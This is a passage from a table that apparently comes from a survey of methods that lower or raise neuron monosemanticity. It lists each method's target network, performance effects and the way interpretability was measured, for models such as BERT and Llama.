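| Reversed deactivation (Wang and colleagues) | Lower | Selected layers of BERT, Swin and a rain-forecasting network | Small gains, up to 0.9 points on GLUE after tuning | Tiny drop per training update; finished networks not compared |
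| Decorrelation penalty (Yan and colleagues) | Raise | One block of a Llama model | 1 to 13 points better than DPO | Indirect, through the spread of activity across neurons |
| Non-negative contrastive learning (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | Raise | Output features | 0.1 to 1.7 points worse with clean labels; up to 13.7 points better with wrong labels | Semantic consistency |
| Sparse autoencoder (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | Raise | New units on top of a frozen network | Up to 0.6 points worse with clean labels; up to 11.5 points better with wrong labels | Semantic consistency, for the new units only |
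| MonoLoRA (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | Raise | Fine-tuning weights of Llama 2 | 2 points better on sentiment; 0.4 points better on instructions | Sparsity only |
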